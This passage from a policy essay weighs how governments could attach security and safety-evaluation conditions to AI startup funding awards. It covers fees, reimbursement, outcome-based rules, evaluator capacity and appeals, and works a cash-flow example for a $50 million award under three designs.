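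The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them was to start only a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The same delay would take up half of a two-year award. A three-month delay would give a startup time to make honest mistakes, and penalties would still apply for most of the programme.

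### Who pays

The simplest way to keep conditions from shutting out entrants is to add the cost of compliance to the award. If the government pays the whole incremental cost, the conditions can't turn an entrant's expected profit into a loss. Officials also have a reason to drop conditions that do little good, because the cost comes out of their own budget.

If the government reimburses an entrant for what it actually spends on meeting the conditions, the entrant has no reason to economise and may charge the programme for security it would have bought anyway. A fixed payment solves part of this, because an entrant that receives $3 million and meets the conditions for $2 million keeps the difference. But the entrant can also save money by hiring a bad auditor, so the government would need to check the auditors.

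Late payment is probably the most likely failure. A startup with little cash can't wait months to be reimbursed, even in full. The government can avoid this by paying in advance and correcting the amount later. Alternatively, it could supply protected machines and testing itself, so the entrant would have no bills to pay but would depend on the government's schedule.

*Certified Safe* proposes using fees from developers to fund subsidies for small and entering firms. Its precedent is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in 2024 got $2.4 billion of its $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety from fees on the companies it regulates. Incumbents would pay most of the cost if the fee rose with revenue. For example, if four entrants needed $3 million each and incumbents had a combined revenue of $100 billion, a fee of 0.012% of that revenue would cover the subsidies.

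The first difficulty is that a support programme can impose terms only on companies that apply, so charging fees to the others would need a legal mandate. *Certified Safe* also warns that fees can create a risk of regulatory capture. An agency that gets half its money from a few large companies may be reluctant to upset them. The legislature can limit this risk by setting the fee and the subsidy in law, so that neither depends on how the agency treats a particular company.

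*Certified Safe* is too optimistic in calling the burden on entrants a "shallow challenge" that subsidies can easily relieve. The same report notes that companies with more products behind them tend to get faster approvals and face lighter demands for evidence. A startup with a subsidy to pay its auditor would still lack years of experience in dealing with auditors.

### What counts as proof

A condition can prescribe a method, such as a hardware key for every login, or require an outcome, such as preventing outsiders from copying a model's weights. It seems that small developers should prefer conditions that require outcomes, because they can choose the cheapest way to meet them. American rules for chemical plants, for example, set 18 performance standards that each site could meet in its own way.

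Mitch and colleagues found that rules that set outcomes can be harder for small organisations to meet. A company has to assess its own risks, write a plan and defend it to an inspector who may disagree about what is enough. Small health-care providers struggled with the risk assessments that US privacy rules required, partly because they had no experts. A security manager who worked under detailed rules for classified information said those rules were easier to understand and follow. A new developer with one security specialist may well prefer a list of specific requirements.

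Companies that work from a list of security measures follow it without thinking about how someone might attack them, and the list goes out of date. Reviewers found that the US government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than ten years. A list of AI security measures would probably need revising every year.

The payment card industry combines the two approaches. Its security standard sets out detailed measures, but a company can use different ones if it proves that they achieve the same objective. Similarly, developers of general-purpose AI in the EU can follow a code of practice or show in some other way that they comply with the law. This choice suits entrants because those with few experts can follow the instructions, while those with unusual systems can use other methods.

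The EU's code also keeps the paperwork lighter for developers of less capable models. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for every provider of a general-purpose model, but the European Commission says the safety and security chapter concerns only the small number of providers with the most advanced models. The Commission also supplies a form for documenting a model. A small company with a modest model therefore has much less to do, though the safety chapter still applies if its model is very capable. Award conditions should likewise depend on the model's capability rather than the company's size.

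A simplified route for small firms should require less reporting but still check that they comply, rather than accept their signed statement that they do. The US health department relied mainly on such self-assessments in the early years of its privacy rules. When it began to audit a sample of organisations, it found that many lacked basic safeguards.

Companies that adapt another developer's model can save even more work. Williams and colleagues suggest that they might update the original documentation instead of writing their own, and might show that the changed model stays within the limits of the original safety case. For a startup, this could replace months of work with a few days. It depends on the original developer sharing enough information, so awards to these companies should require them to choose a base model with adequate documentation.

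Entrants that hold several awards or sell in several markets would also save money if authorities accepted one another's audits. Three separate audits at $500,000 each cost $1.5 million, and most of the questions will be the same. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends minimising duplicate reporting and notes that companies already produce much of the information for their own use. But if an auditor misses a flaw, every authority that relied on the audit misses it too. To reduce that risk, authorities could accept a common core audit and each add one or two tests of their own.

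### Preventing a queue for evaluators

An entrant can meet every condition and still fail because no one is available to verify that it has. Mitch and colleagues describe how slow approvals under FedRAMP led some federal agencies to use cloud services that it had not approved. US enforcement of health privacy had a similar shortage of staff. The number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to just 60 at one point, while complaints and breaches rose.

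Williams and colleagues warn that if many more developers have to produce safety cases, there may be too few experts to help write them, and regulators may have less time to read each one. So setting the threshold for requiring safety cases too low can reduce safety as well as competition.

The agreement can set a deadline for the evaluator, but it also has to say what happens if the evaluator misses it. An automatic pass could let a dangerous model through, while an automatic fail would punish the entrant for a delay it didn't cause. A better rule would extend the award by the length of the delay at the government's expense. For a $50 million award over two years, each month of extension would cost about $2.1 million, giving the government a strong incentive to hire another evaluator.

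The deadline also has to be realistic. A 1938 law gave the FDA only 60 days to block an unsafe drug, and Congress raised the limit to 180 days in 1962. The median review time for a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, even though the FDA approved many more drugs that year. *Certified Safe* takes this as a sign that regulators get faster with experience. But even 11 months would use up almost half of a two-year award, so an AI programme would need a much quicker process from the start.

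Approving several evaluators shortens the wait for results. Suppose ten entrants finish their models in the same month and each evaluation takes two weeks. The last entrant waits 20 weeks if there is one evaluator and six weeks if there are four. Staggering the test dates would also help and would cost almost nothing.

If entrants can choose among evaluators, they may pick the most lenient one. The agency can instead assign and pay evaluators itself. It also needs to check their work. Researchers who tested the scanning tools behind the payment card standard found that some missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious security holes received certificates. An AI agency could occasionally give its evaluators a model with a planted fault and check whether they find it.

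Outside researchers could add some testing capacity for free. *The California Report* says thousands of people are willing to look for risks in AI models, but companies' terms of service often forbid it. More than 350 researchers and others signed a letter in 2024 asking for legal protection for such work. An award could require the entrant to allow good-faith testing of any model it releases. But a small team may then have to read a lot of poor reports, and outside testing can't replace confidential tests before release.

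An entrant should be able to appeal a test result, because one mistake could end the company. Without a limit, though, a developer with a dangerous model could keep appealing. The agreement could allow one appeal, in which a second evaluator repeats only the disputed test within 30 days. The entrant would keep its chips during that time but couldn't release the model. If the appeal succeeds, the agency should pay for it.

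### One $50 million award under three designs

Suppose a startup has $9 million in the bank, spends $1 million a month, and applies for a $50 million award. The government takes six months to decide, then provides $26 million of computing and $24 million of cash over two years. The cash arrives at $1 million a month, which exactly covers the startup's normal spending. The startup has no revenue before the award ends in month 30.

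The conditions cost $1 million for equipment and $250,000 a month for staff and audits. That comes to $4 million in the first year, the top of the modest budget worked out earlier. The startup's model becomes worth stealing in month 16, and the startup is poorly secured from then until the required protection works.

Under the first design, the protection has to work on the day of the application. Under the second, the duties begin when a test shows that the model has reached the month-16 level. Tests take place every three months, and the test in month 18 shows this. The startup begins paying that month, and the protection works from month 21. The third design has the same dates, but the government reimburses the startup for each bill after three months.

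| Design | Cash when the award begins | Lowest cash balance | When the money runs out | Time poorly secured | Extra cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All duties due at application | $0.5 million | −$5.5 million | Month 8 | None, if it survives | None |
| Duties phased by capability | $3 million | −$1 million | Month 26 | 5 months | None |
| Phased duties, costs reimbursed | $3 million | $1.25 million | Never | 5 months | $4 million |

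Under the first design, which looks the safest, the startup goes bankrupt two months after it wins unless investors put in another $5.5 million. If it loses the competition, it will have spent $2.5 million on security by the time it finds out.

Phasing the duties leaves the startup only $1 million short, which it could perhaps borrow against a finished model. But it holds a valuable model for five months without proper protection. The government could prevent this by starting the duties five months earlier, in month 13, but the startup would then run out of money in month 21 instead of month 26.

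Reimbursement removes that conflict. The government can start the duties in month 13 for a total of $5.25 million, about a tenth of the award, and the startup is never poorly secured. Advance payment would be safer still, because a startup with $1.5 million in the bank in month 18, instead of $3 million, would run out of cash while waiting for its first reimbursement.

Phasing matters less once the government is paying. Starting the duties on the first day of the award would cost the government $7 million, only $1.75 million more than starting in month 13, and the startup's security would no longer depend on a test detecting the danger in time. But if the conditions required 25 security specialists at $10 million a year, the same seven-month delay would save about $5.8 million in wages. The cheap duties should therefore begin with the award, and the expensive ones should wait until the model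 approaches the level that requires them.
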